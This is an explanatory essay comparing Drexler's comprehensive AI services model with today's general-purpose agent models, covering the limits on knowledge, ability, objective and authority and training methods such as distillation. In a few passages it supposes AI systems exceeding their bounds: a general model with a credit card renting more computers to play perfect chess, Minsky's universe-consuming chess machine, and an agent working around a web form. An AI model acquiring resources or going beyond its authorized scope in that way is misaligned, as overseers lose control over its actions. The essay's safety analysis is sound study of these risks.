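# General-purpose agent models versus specialized narrow AI services

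## AI services, agents and general-purpose models

A narrow AI service does one kind of job, such as translating a document or spotting a forged signature, and then stops. A general-purpose agent model is a single trained AI system that can do many kinds of multi-step work, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether advanced AI will consist mostly of services or agents, and about how much the answer matters. The fullest case for services is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that a large collection of services could match and then surpass human ability across the board without a central all-purpose machine, and that this would be a safer route to that level of ability. He called this approach comprehensive AI services,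 or CAIS. Since then, the leading AI companies have put much of their effort into single models that search the web, write software and operate a computer.

### Drexler's model

Drexler uses "service" roughly as software engineers do, for a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A service must deliver a bounded result, using bounded resources, in bounded time. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on the LessWrong forum, gives the same definition and contrasts services with a general AI that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

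A bounded service can still draw on very broad knowledge. Drexler gives the example of a superhuman translator, which might need knowledge of psychology, geophysics and engineering to translate a difficult text well. But each job consists of turning one text into another, and requires no plans beyond that.

Drexler argues that a collection of narrow services can be general because it can produce new services. He treats general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and in a world of services a new capability is a new service. Suppose a client wants something that no existing service provides. One service interprets the request and asks the client to clarify it. Others propose designs, build a candidate, criticize it and test it, and another monitors the product in use and feeds the results into the next version. Each of these jobs is bounded, but together they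 can extend the collection toward any task people ask for. This doesn't require a component that can do everything, provided that no single service requires every competence.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and services as tiles laid over it, with large tiles for broad services and small ones for narrow services. A gap between tiles represents a service that nobody has built yet. Coordination, which matches each task to the right tile, is itself a service. Similarly, a company employs chemists, accountants and engineers who mostly could not do one another's work, and together they do things no individual could.

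In the rival picture, which Drexler associates with Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a single agent rewrites itself to become more capable while it pursues goals in the world. The same system develops and uses new abilities, and outsiders cannot easily see either process. In CAIS, development is separate from use. Stable systems build other stable systems, and people can test each product before they release it. AI still speeds up AI research, and progress may be very fast, but the improvement happens across a whole research process. Most of the hoped-for safety comes from separating development from use, which gives people many points at which to inspect and restrict the parts.

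Drexler was partly describing AI as it was in 2019, when it came in separate systems, and partly advising developers to keep it that way. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, compared these systems to older machines. Evolution had to produce one body that could run, lift and fight, whereas engineers built the car, the crane and the gun. Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo were likewise separate AIs, and Alexander saw no reason to write one program that did both jobs.

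Drexler's model includes agents as one class of service among others. An agent is a system that chooses actions over a series of steps toward some end, taking account of the results of its earlier actions. Drexler counts a self-driving car as an agent, and he expected services that develop stable, task-oriented agents on demand. He also wrote that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", where CAI stands for comprehensive AI and AGI for artificial general intelligence. The same services that build useful products could build a dangerous self-modifying agent, and he thought it likely that somebody would build general agents of the classic kind unless others actively prevented it. Services that interact closely might also develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler therefore claims that nobody needs the dangerous kind of agent to get the benefits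 of advanced AI, but he does not claim that such agents will never appear.

### Foundation models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The systems that now compete with Drexler's picture start from a foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on a vast, mixed body of text, code and often images before they settle on any particular use for it. In this first stage, called pre-training, the network mostly predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions improve. Because the training material touches on nearly everything people write about, the finished model has at least some skill at many tasks.

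Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as customers' questions paired with good replies. It adjusts the weights the model already has, so it costs far less than building a new model. It also tends to leave most of the model's earlier abilities in place.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts, rather than on example answers as in ordinary fine-tuning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person rates the outcome, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to good outcomes more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate a method, so the model can find new ones. Training on tasks that take many steps in a browser or on a computer is called agentic reinforcement learning, and it is the kind of training behind the current concern about models pursuing goals.

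Drexler knew reinforcement learning well and did not think it threatened his model. He granted that it tends to produce black boxes, but expected developers to use it to train focused skills that would become components of larger modular systems. He also stressed that learning and competence are distinct. A system trained by reward receives no reward when people use it, and each released version can be software that no longer changes.

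### One request, handled in two ways

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September 2026, shows how far the parts have since been combined. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and work on alignment, meaning efforts to make the model's behaviour match what people intend. Business Today's *OpenAI has announced GPT 6 Astra, says the “AGI era” has arrived* lists web search, code execution, file search and computer use among its tools. In computer use, software around the model sends it an image of the screen, the model returns an instruction to click or type, and the software carries out the instruction and sends the next image. Developers therefore don't need to build a dedicated connection to every application, as Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

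Suppose a town engineer asks a model, in a single request, to find ten years of water-level readings for the local river, put them on a web page with a chart that visitors can filter by season, and make sure the page works. The model searches the web, finds the river authority's site, and fills in a form in the browser to download the readings. It writes a program to clean the readings and draw the chart, runs it, and fixes an error. Then it opens the new page and tries the filter. The winter button leaves the chart blank, so the model checks its code, finds that the code assigns each December to the wrong winter, fixes the mistake and tests the page again.

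The example of the engineer and the river is invented, but it uses the kinds of step that OpenAI lists, including online research, filling in forms, analysing data, generating plots, creating a website, checking that its features work and troubleshooting on-screen problems. Riley (2026) reported a successor on 17 November in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*. The successor's showpiece is more ambitious than the river chart. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra modelled a car's suspension on a mountain road in the programming language Python, animated it in the 3D program Blender, and prepared drawings and a parts list for building a radio-controlled car.

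Companies showcase their models' best results. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score still leaves plenty of room for error, but it comes from one trained model attempting the whole job.

If four specialist services handled the engineer's request instead, a coordinating service would split it into tasks and assign them to the other three. A search service takes a description of the data and returns a file. A programming service takes the file and a specification and returns the code for a page. A testing service takes the page and a list of what should happen when someone clicks, and returns a list of faults. When the winter button fails, the coordinating service passes the fault to the programming service, which returns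 a new version for the testing service to check. If all goes well, the engineer gets much the same page.

The two arrangements behave differently when something goes wrong. If the search service cannot deal with the authority's form, the coordinator has to report failure or find another service that handles forms. The programming service cannot help, because it has no skill at finding data and no connection to the web. A general model might look for another copy of the readings, write a script that fetches them page by page, or look up how other people got past the form. This freedom to try other methods is a large part of what customers pay for, and specialization would remove it.

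Some commercial systems combine the two approaches. Techzine's *Perplexity Computer assigns tasks to AI agents* describes a product from February 2026 that breaks a request into subtasks and sends them to different models: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for the core reasoning, Google's Gemini for deep research, Veo 3.1 for video, and several others. This structure resembles CAIS, and Veo is a specialist, but Opus and Gemini are general-purpose models, and either could attempt much of the work that Perplexity assigns to the other.

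OpenAI has meanwhile combined products it once sold separately. The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long-awaited "super app" as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* reports that the company merged Operator, which operated a web browser, and deep research, which ran long searches, into ChatGPT Agent. In July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which combined its chatbot with its coding tool, Codex.

### Component models and instances

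Product names and diagrams can hide how many different systems are at work. A component model is one set of trained weights used as part of a larger system. An instance is one running copy of a component model, with its own instructions and context (the text and images it is working from). A company can start a new instance for a job and shut it down afterwards.

OpenAI's Dots, always-on agents introduced in September 2026, illustrate the difference between agents and the model they run on. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that Dots run on their own cloud computers, and that users can set rules for what the agents may do and when they must ask permission. Dots use GPT-6 Astra. If a firm has three hundred Dots on three hundred projects, all running on the same version of Astra, it has at least three hundred instances but only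 one set of weights, so its workforce may be less varied than it seems.

Drexler saw the appeal of this kind of copying. A machine can download competence that takes a person years to acquire. His example was a fleet of self-driving cars that pool what they record on the road. If one car needs *T* hours to gather a given amount of experience, *N* cars need *T*/*N* hours, and each bears 1/*N* of the cost of training. His cars all did the same job, but copies of one model can also do different jobs. The engineer's four services could be four instances of Astra, one with instructions to search, one to write code, one to test and one to coordinate. Their messages might look exactly like those between four specialists, even though the instance doing the testing ran on weights that could also search, write code and plan. Permissions might stop it from using those abilities on this job without removing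 them from the weights.

A model like GPT-6.2 Astra fits neither side of the 2019 debate very well. Like a CAIS product, it comes out of a separate development process, is released in numbered versions, and does not have to rewrite its own weights to finish a job. But it combines skills that Drexler expected developers to spread over many components. He saw little reason for a system that translates or designs aircraft to also contain the machinery for developing AI. InfoCity reports that Astra, which makes slides and spreadsheets for ChatGPT subscribers, is also OpenAI's first public system to reach the company's "high" level for the ability to speed up AI development.

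A general-purpose agent model combines breadth with goal pursuit. Breadth is the range of different tasks that a single component model can do well. Goal pursuit is a tendency, visible in the model's behavior, to keep working toward a goal and to change its approach when something blocks the way. Does training one broad model to pursue goals remove the safety that people hoped to gain from specialization?

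## Four kinds of specialization and the safety each was meant to give

The safety a general model loses depends on which kind of specialization it lacks. Developers can limit what an AI system knows, what it can do, what its training rewards, or which tools and resources it may use. A system can be narrow in one of these respects and very broad in another, just as a bank teller may know how the vault works and be able to turn the handle but not have the combination. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* relies on all four limits, sometimes on more than one in the same passage.

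### What each limit excludes

Limited knowledge prevents a system from making plans that depend on facts it lacks. A system with no information about people or computer networks has no basis for planning to deceive its supervisor or break into a server. In section 9.3 of his report, Drexler argues that information absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. Reasoning can fill some gaps, but nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from physics alone. Section 9.4 extends the point to collections of services, since a component can't pass on information it doesn't have.

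Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had already proposed controlling the information that goes into a system, which he called knowledge metering. In one of his examples, a system that has seen no Chinese or Klingon cannot guess the vocabulary, however intelligent it is. He admitted that the limit on what a system can know is less clear when it is given informal writing about the world, because it is very hard to judge how much a capable system could infer from it.

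Limited ability means that a system can't do certain tasks, whoever asks and for whatever reason. This rules out harm from off-task ability, which is anything a system can do that its present task doesn't require. If a customer-service program can't write working malware, a criminal can't use it to write some, and a garbled instruction can't cause it to. Drexler relies on limited ability in section 8.3 and in section 9.3, where he expects abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, to be "reliably absent". He also applies the idea to planning. In section 11.6 he writes that optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", and in section 8.5 he argues that a system optimized for efficiency should have little machinery for off-task planning, and so little with which to form a harmful plan.

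A limited training objective rewards only results on a bounded task. This is meant to keep training from producing a system that pursues distant or lasting effects. In Section 8.4, Drexler considers objectives limited in space, time and scope, which give no reward for effects far away or years later. Developers can also penalize resource use and side effects that people would mind. The system may still cause distant effects by accident, but Drexler claims that optimization will not actively favor them.

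Limited authority restricts a task's scope, meaning the actions, systems and resources that the task authorizes. This rules out direct effects outside the job. In section 23.6 Drexler observes that ordinary objectives come with limits on purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. For example, self-driving software drives particular cars, usually on particular streets, and he expected future cancer research systems to run their experiments in particular laboratories. Administrators set authority through passwords, network rules and budgets rather than in a model's weights, and they can change it in an afternoon.

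### Drexler's list of constraints

Section 12.7 of Drexler's report lists six ways to constrain an AI system from outside. Their advantage is that developers can use them without understanding the system's internal representations. Drexler thought it unwise to assume that developers would have that understanding.

- **Knowledge metering** controls which information a system receives.
- **Model distillation** limits how much information it holds, by producing a more compact model that can still do the required work.
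- **Checkpoint and restart** controls what it retains. Each job starts from a saved copy, so nothing the system picked up on the last job carries over.
- **Focused curricula** train each specialist on material for its own task.
- **Specialist composition** combines several specialists to handle a complex task.
- **Optimization as a constraint** favors designs that spend few resources on anything the task doesn't need.

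Metering, distillation and restarting all limit knowledge. Focused curricula limit both ability and the training objective, while optimization for efficiency mainly limits ability. Composition restores breadth that the other measures take away, although separately trained specialists can also check one another's work.

None of the six restricts authority. Drexler treats permissions elsewhere, as a normal part of specifying a job, and perhaps they seemed less pressing when a typical AI product returned a label or a sentence. Permissions matter much more for an agent that can operate a computer. They are also the limit that ordinary customers can set themselves, as with OpenAI's Dots.

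Drexler gave an earlier version of this list, with five techniques, in his 2015 report. He warned that they cannot ensure safety on their own, since someone could combine specialists into a system whose abilities are effectively unconstrained.

### The race car and the bus

Drexler expected limited ability to arrive almost by itself, as a by-product of thrift. In section 8.3 he compares AI systems to vehicles. A race car cannot carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record, because a design that is very good for one job is usually bad for the other. In the same way, he argues, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. He gives the reason in one sentence: "Because off-task capabilities are costly, they will be excluded by cost-sensitive optimization." Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

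1. Capacity, meaning the size of a model and the computation it needs, costs money.
2. Off-task ability uses capacity and adds no value on the task.
3. Developers optimize their systems for performance on the task and for low cost.
4. Therefore the systems they arrive at will lack off-task ability.

If the premises are true, competition makes systems safer at no extra cost. A company that wants the cheapest good translator ends up with one that can do little else. Computing may be too cheap for this to happen, so Drexler suggests in section 8.5 that developers comparing designs could count computation as more expensive than it really is, solely to remove what the task doesn't need.

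Suppose a developer scores each design as *V* − *λC*, where *V* is the value of its work on the task, *C* is the capacity it uses, and *λ* is how heavily the developer counts capacity. Removing an off-task ability saves some capacity, Δ*C*, but may also lose some value, Δ*V*, so it improves the score only if *λ*Δ*C* exceeds Δ*V*. Taking the passenger seats out of a race car saves a lot of metal without slowing the car, so removal improves the score whenever *λ* is above zero. Drexler's remedy amounts to raising *λ*. The argument is weak when an off-task ability uses exactly the same parts of the network as the task itself, because Δ*C* is then zero and no value of *λ* makes removal worthwhile.

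Skills in a neural network can share weights, unlike seats and engines, which need separate metal. A service that repairs security flaws in software has to recognize a flaw, understand how the program fails, and check that the repair works. Much of that understanding would also help someone exploit the flaw. The dangerous ability required no extra investment, and trying to remove it would probably damage the useful one. So even though this service has a single, legitimate job, the premise that off-task ability uses capacity without adding value is false here.

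Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, seems to be an example on a much larger scale. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the cybersecurity abilities that contributed to Anthropic's decision not to release the model publicly came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, without explicit training for them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the abilities independently and found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. But the explanation of where the abilities came from is Anthropic's own. Mythos is also a general model, so it is only indirect evidence about what would happen in a model trained solely for ordinary programming.

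A small experiment in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained networks on puzzles made of ones and zeros. In an easy puzzle, the network had to report whether one particular group of four digits contained an odd or even number of ones. In the hard puzzle, it had to do the same for four such groups at once, 16 digits in all. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the easy and hard puzzles together, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, and most of those needed no more than about 200 million. When they trained another 40 on the hard puzzle alone, none had learned it after two billion.

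The networks probably learned to handle the small groups first and then combined the answers. A developer who wanted only the hard skill would also get the four easy ones, and would need less training than someone who tried to avoid them. In related networks, Michaud and colleagues also found that separate skills were often entangled, so removing neurons that mattered little to one skill did not reliably erase another.

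The researchers call the puzzle fairly contrived and note that developers can train a self-driving car without a broad library of text. The extra skills in this experiment were also parts of the skill they wanted to train, so it doesn't follow that learning to translate must bring skill at chess.

Drexler's argument holds in a weaker form. A vision system trained from scratch on photographs will not learn to prove theorems, because that would need a great deal of machinery that recognizing photographs doesn't. The argument covers distant abilities like this one, but not neighboring abilities that use the same machinery. Drexler is more careful in section 9.4, where he allows that a trained system might perform unknown tasks, but not tasks that are "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". That still allows for a dangerous ability that needs few extra resources or is useful for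 the job.

### Why a translator may know almost everything

Drexler's superhuman translator has knowledge of everything from psychology to engineering. Section 21 of his report predicts that developers will have strong incentives to keep adding such knowledge, and argues that the system should stay safe because its task remains bounded, not because its knowledge is limited.

He describes translation as a function from strings to strings, meaning that it takes in text and returns text. Training rewards the system for a good translation, but not for anything that happens afterward. If the text is a contract, training rewards an accurate translation whether or not anyone signs the contract. Knowledge of contract law helps the system only by improving the wording. No one has to define translation formally, because the examples, the scoring and the limits on computing power define the task well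 enough.

Drexler considers broad knowledge harmless when the training objective is bounded, so breadth of knowledge alone does not remove the safety he expected from services. He anticipated the range of facts in modern models and regarded it as valuable, although critics sometimes treat it as a refutation of his view. The dangerous profile he describes in section 7.6 combines "information, competencies, and goals". A model that knows far more than its job requires might still be safe if its objective stays narrow, but he says in section 21.8 that the same knowledge used to pursue unconstrained profit could create "enormous risks".

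The translation example weakens Drexler's cost argument, though. He reports that Google had trained one network to translate between 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the same number that its system for a single pair used, and that the combined network performed reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. He also describes a mixture of experts, a network that contains many specialized parts but uses only a few of them on any given piece of text. Google's researchers had used this design to increase capacity more than a thousandfold, to 137 billion parameters, with only minor losses in computational efficiency. The idle parts still take up memory, but if they add so little computation, developers have much less reason to remove them to save money.

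Defining translation as a function from strings to strings raises a further difficulty, because the same description fits a chatbot or a program that receives a request and returns commands for another computer. The training that relates a translator's inputs to its outputs must therefore be what keeps it narrow, and that training has changed since 2019. Michaud and colleagues note that developers who want a model for one domain now typically fine-tune a general foundation model rather than train a new one from scratch.

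Alexander used Google Translate in 2019 as an example of a separate, single-purpose AI. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, announced that the service would use Google's general-purpose Gemini model for text. Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* later reported that some users could get the upgraded service to chat instead of translating. The consequences were mostly comic. The service still had a narrow job, but its underlying model had been trained to do much more than translate. A network trained only to translate would not have been able to chat with users.

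*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Google Translate Research Team turned a general model into a translator while trying to keep some of its other abilities. The team started with Gemma 3, a general model whose weights anyone can download, fine-tuned it on translations, and then used reinforcement learning to improve their quality. Generic instruction-following examples made up 30% of the fine-tuning data, both to preserve the model's general abilities and to prevent overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. During reinforcement learning, one of the scores covered reasoning and other general skills.

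Neither training stage included images, but the finished models could still translate text in photographs, and the largest did so better than before. The team evaluated only translation, so its results don't show how well TranslateGemma can write code or make plans.

Specialization made the models more efficient. On an automatic score where lower is better, the TranslateGemma model with 12 billion parameters averaged 3.60, compared with 4.04 for the general Gemma 3 model with 27 billion. This comparison favors the specialist because the team had used a version of the same score as a training reward, but the specialist also did slightly better on a measure not used in training. But when professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs, the smaller specialist did worse than the larger general model in seven of them.

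*ReMova* (2026) found a similar trade-off in English-to-Belarusian translation. After fine-tuning, the general model Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, performed about as well as a dedicated translation model with 3.3 billion. Drexler was right that a specialist can do the same work with less capacity, here a little over a quarter as much. But his argument also requires that pressure to economize removes off-task ability, and TranslateGemma suggests that developers can shrink a model while deliberately keeping its general skills.

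### Cases where the limits disagree

An AI translator with encyclopedic knowledge is broad in knowledge but narrow in authority, because it only returns text. If its developers trained it only on translation, its objective is narrow too, and Drexler's argument applies in full. It could still do great harm by mistranslating one clause of a ceasefire agreement, but that would be an error in its assigned work, and careful checking is the natural defense. If its developers started from a general model, only the last part of its training was narrow, and users may be able to use abilities unrelated to translation. Much of its safety might then depend on its limited authority.

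An ordinary chess engine receives a position and returns a legal move, and it has no information about anything beyond the board. Its modest goal contributes less to its safety than it seems to, because nobody knows how much computation perfect chess would need. In a 2015 report, Drexler recalls a conversation from around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who was then chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might first convert the resources of the universe into computers.

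A real chess engine can't follow Minsky's plan because its knowledge, ability and authority are all too limited. It contains no information about computers and has no way to obtain more of them. It also stops searching when its time runs out. If someone gave a general model the aim of perfect chess, a company credit card and a cloud-computing account, renting more machines would be an obvious move, and it would matter a great deal whether the model's training had taught it when to stop.

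A hypothetical trading program receives only price data and can only place orders to buy and sell. Its knowledge and abilities are about as narrow as a developer could make them. But its objective is profit, which has no natural limit, and its owner lets it trade every share on the exchange with borrowed money. If a data fault made falling prices look like rising ones, the program could buy heavily, run up losses, and disturb prices for everyone else. It would cause all this harm by trading, which is its job, without using any off-task ability.

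Limiting the program's authority, for example by capping how much it could borrow, would have helped most here. Drexler gives money-maximizers as an example of agents with open-ended goals that present "particularly difficult problems". He was thinking of highly adaptive agents, but the trading program shows that a narrow system can cause some of the same problems if its owner gives it enough authority.

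The opposite arrangement is a general model that may call only one function. For example, a travel company might have GPT-6 Astra look up tomorrow's weather through a function that accepts only the name of a town from a fixed list. The model keeps its general knowledge and can still write software, but its only direct action is to request a forecast. If the company replaced this function with one that runs any command on a company computer, the model would still have one function but could do almost anything the computer can do. The range of instructions each tool accepts and the effects it can have are therefore a better measure of a model's authority than the number of tools.

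The model can also influence people through its written replies. A customer may act on a persuasive but false answer, and restricting the model's tools doesn't prevent this. Drexler suggested in 2015 that specialists might return results only in fixed formats, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. If the travel company's model could return only a temperature and a chance of rain, it would lose most of this influence, but the company would also lose nearly all the benefit of using a general model.

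Limited authority is the only one of the four limits that applies to this model, and it holds only while software enforces it. If an administrator later adds a second tool, the model could use it for other tasks, because its off-task abilities are already in its weights. The same mistake would add much less to what a program without those abilities could do.

### The four limits compared

| Kind of specialization | What developers limit | Hazard it excludes | Where Drexler relies on it | What can still go wrong |
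|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited knowledge | The information a system receives and keeps | Plans that depend on facts the system lacks | Sections 9.3, 9.4 and 12.7 | The system may infer missing facts, and some jobs require broad knowledge |
| Limited ability | The tasks a system can perform | Harmful off-task work, through misuse or malfunction | Sections 8.3, 8.5, 9.3 and 12.7 | Off-task ability may come free with on-task training, and the task itself may be dangerous |
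| Limited training objective | The results that training rewards | Training that shapes a system to seek distant or lasting effects | Sections 8.4, 21.2 and 21.8 | Earlier training may have rewarded other things, and an objective such as profit may have no ceiling |
| Limited authority | The actions, systems and resources a task authorizes | Direct effects outside the task's scope | Section 23.6 | Permitted actions and written replies may do harm, and the permissions may be too wide or badly enforced |

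## Why breadth came to sit in one model

Besides the drawbacks of off-task ability, Drexler had another reason to expect components to stay narrow. He doubted that anyone would find "a compelling advantage" in training one undifferentiated system end to end on radically different tasks. In end-to-end training, a single procedure adjusts a whole network, from raw input to final result, without engineers designing separate parts for separate steps. In section 17.4 of his report, Drexler imagines a system meant to hold conversations, guide vehicles and do AI research, and asks what inputs, internal design, outputs and objectives would let developers train it well on every task.

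His doubt came from the state of transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on one task to improve it on another. Research from 2017 had shown how hard this was even across similar games. If developers struggle to transfer skill between games, they have little reason to teach driving and philosophy to the same network. He adds a practical obstacle in section 18.5. Researchers training one system on several Atari games could not simply scale and add the scores, and had to keep adjusting them so that each game still gave a useful signal.

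Drexler did want systems to draw on wide experience. He points out that a system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, although this happens often on playgrounds. He proposed a separate component that would learn about people in many settings and serve many applications. He also wrote that if he was wrong, and end-to-end training of very broad systems proved cheap and gave good products, engineers might no longer be able to identify, separate and intensively test the parts.

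### The price of starting from scratch

Language models gave developers a way around the transfer problem. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the change through OpenAI's early models. GPT-1, from 2018, used general pre-training followed by adaptation to a task. GPT-2, released in February 2019, soon after Drexler's report, could attempt several tasks from a prompt in ordinary language, without being trained specifically for them. With GPT-3, users could put a few worked examples in the prompt and the model would often infer the task. Drexler had wondered what objective could cover such different work. These abilities all came from a single pre-training objective, predicting the next piece of text, which covered most things people can write down.

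In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett still agreed with much of Drexler's model but thought it had missed foundation models. He had the impression that Drexler expected developers to train a new model from scratch for every job, using as little computation as the job needed, though he allowed that Drexler might not have intended this. He argued that this approach might make sense while training is cheap, but becomes very wasteful when good performance requires an enormous training run.

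In Barnett's example, which uses invented figures, it costs $1 trillion to train a model from scratch for any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. Twenty tasks then cost $20 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the same twenty tasks cost $1.019 trillion, about a twentieth as much. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but each later task costs $1 billion instead of $1 trillion.

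More generally, let *c* be the cost of training for one task from scratch, *F* the cost of the general model, *a* the cost of adapting it to each task, and *n* the number of tasks. The general route is cheaper when *F* + *na* < *nc*, or *n* > *F*/(*c* − *a*). With Barnett's figures, that threshold is 999/999 = 1, so the general model is cheaper from the second task onward.

This result depends on the assumption that learning one narrow task from scratch costs as much as learning everything. If a narrow model cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 999/99, and the general model would need eleven tasks to pay off. Training from scratch may still be better for tasks that are very cheap to learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. But an economy contains thousands of tasks, so the conclusion holds even if the numbers change considerably.

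The arithmetic explains why models share a starting point, but not why they stay broad afterward. Barnett expected developers to compress a model once they had adapted it, because a generalist costs more to run. He thought a model acting as a chief executive might need very general abilities, while a translator could manage with far less. His figures would also fit a single foundation model adapted into thousands of narrow ones.

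Drexler revisited his report in the same year. In section 13, he had argued that a general agent would be more complex than a collection of services because it has to pack many functions into one system. He now granted that language models show how a single system can have broad functions, and that this weakens the argument significantly, though not decisively. He also thought this breadth helped his case, because a general model is easy to adapt to a focused role.

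He conceded less about reinforcement learning, writing that systems trained that way had benefited from unspecialized pre-training but remained specialized in practical use. That was a fair description in 2023. By the summer of 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to build single models that could reason, write software and operate tools.

### Training on a mixture of environments

The most direct way to make an agent model broad is to train it on many kinds of work in the same run. Each kind needs an environment that supplies tasks, tools and some way to check the result. Developers mix the environments because a network trained on one skill after another can lose the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

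*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such a mixture in unusual detail. The mixture included more than 85,000 agent tasks, nearly three-fifths of which involved searching the web.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Environment | Where the prompts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools | Generated by AI |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real code and tests | Extracted from existing material |
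| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real programming notebook | Extracted from existing material |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated by AI | Generated by AI |

For the software tasks, DeepSeek collected bug reports from GitHub along with the changes that fixed them. An AI agent then installed each program and ran its tests. DeepSeek accepted the resulting environment only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

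The general tasks required more invention. Given a category such as travel planning, an AI agent gathered data, wrote tools for looking things up, and created a task and a program to check the answer. In one task, a traveler wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, with no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant repeated. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a lot of searching, but a short program can check a plan immediately. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments.

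An experiment in the same work bears on Drexler's doubts about transfer. DeepSeek took a version of the model from before reinforcement learning and trained it only on the synthetic general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, although its training had not included their tools or environments. Reinforcement learning on only code and search, which DeepSeek had used for an earlier release, did not improve results on these benchmarks.

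So practice at programming and searching did not automatically make a model better at tasks such as handling an airline's customers. Skills transferred when the model practiced in a wide variety of environments. DeepSeek made this comparison itself, and the two models may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that Drexler was right about the difficulty but underestimated how easily developers could produce variety, in this case by having an AI system build the practice environments.

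### Training specialists and then merging them

Mixing has a drawback, because different kinds of work benefit from different training settings. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the example of a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning. A weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics, while other domains needed different strengths. A developer who trains a separate specialist for each domain can choose the best settings for each and combine the results later.

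In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of one or more teacher models. Drexler had listed it as a way to keep a model compact and limit what it knows. Developers now also use it to combine the abilities of several models into one, and it is the usual way to do so.

DeepSeek had done this on a small scale in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes transferring patterns of checking and reflection from a separate reasoning model to a general one, while controlling the style and length of the general model's answers.

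*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a fuller version with three specialists, for reasoning, agent work and general chat. Each specialist was trained on a small set of worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The team collected millions of responses from the three, discarded truncated text, wrong answers and improper tool calls, and trained the base model on the rest. The team said it wanted a single open model that excelled at agent work, reasoning and coding together, which it thought nobody had yet built. On twelve benchmarks, the finished model ranked third among those the team compared in July 2025.

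*DeepSeek-V3.2* follows a similar plan, with specialist models in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek trained each specialist from the same base model with large amounts of reinforcement learning, then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. A model trained on this data performed only slightly below the specialists, and a further round of mixed reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

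The finished model scored 92.5 on a mathematics competition, 51.4 on a test of difficult web searches and 80.3 on a test of customer service. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 88.3, 54.9 and 80.2 on the same tests. The claim that merging lost almost no skill comes from the developer, but it bears directly on Drexler's prediction. Developers had found a practical reason to prefer one system, since customers could get nearly all the skill of six specialists without choosing among them.

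Later models changed the merging step. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final round of distillation that restores abilities lost between stages of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the mixed reinforcement learning entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teacher models.

In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempt at a task instead of copying a teacher's finished answer. At each point in the attempt, a teacher supplies the probability it would give to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. DeepSeek writes the quantity that training reduces as

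*L*(*θ*) = Σ *w*ᵢ · *D*(*π*_θ ‖ *π*ᵢ)

Here *π*_θ stands for the student's probabilities, *π*ᵢ for those of teacher *i*, and *w*ᵢ for the importance the developers assign to that teacher. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose only two continuations are possible, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. Because the student trains on its own attempts, it also gets guidance at points it reached by making a mistake, which a teacher's polished answer might never include.

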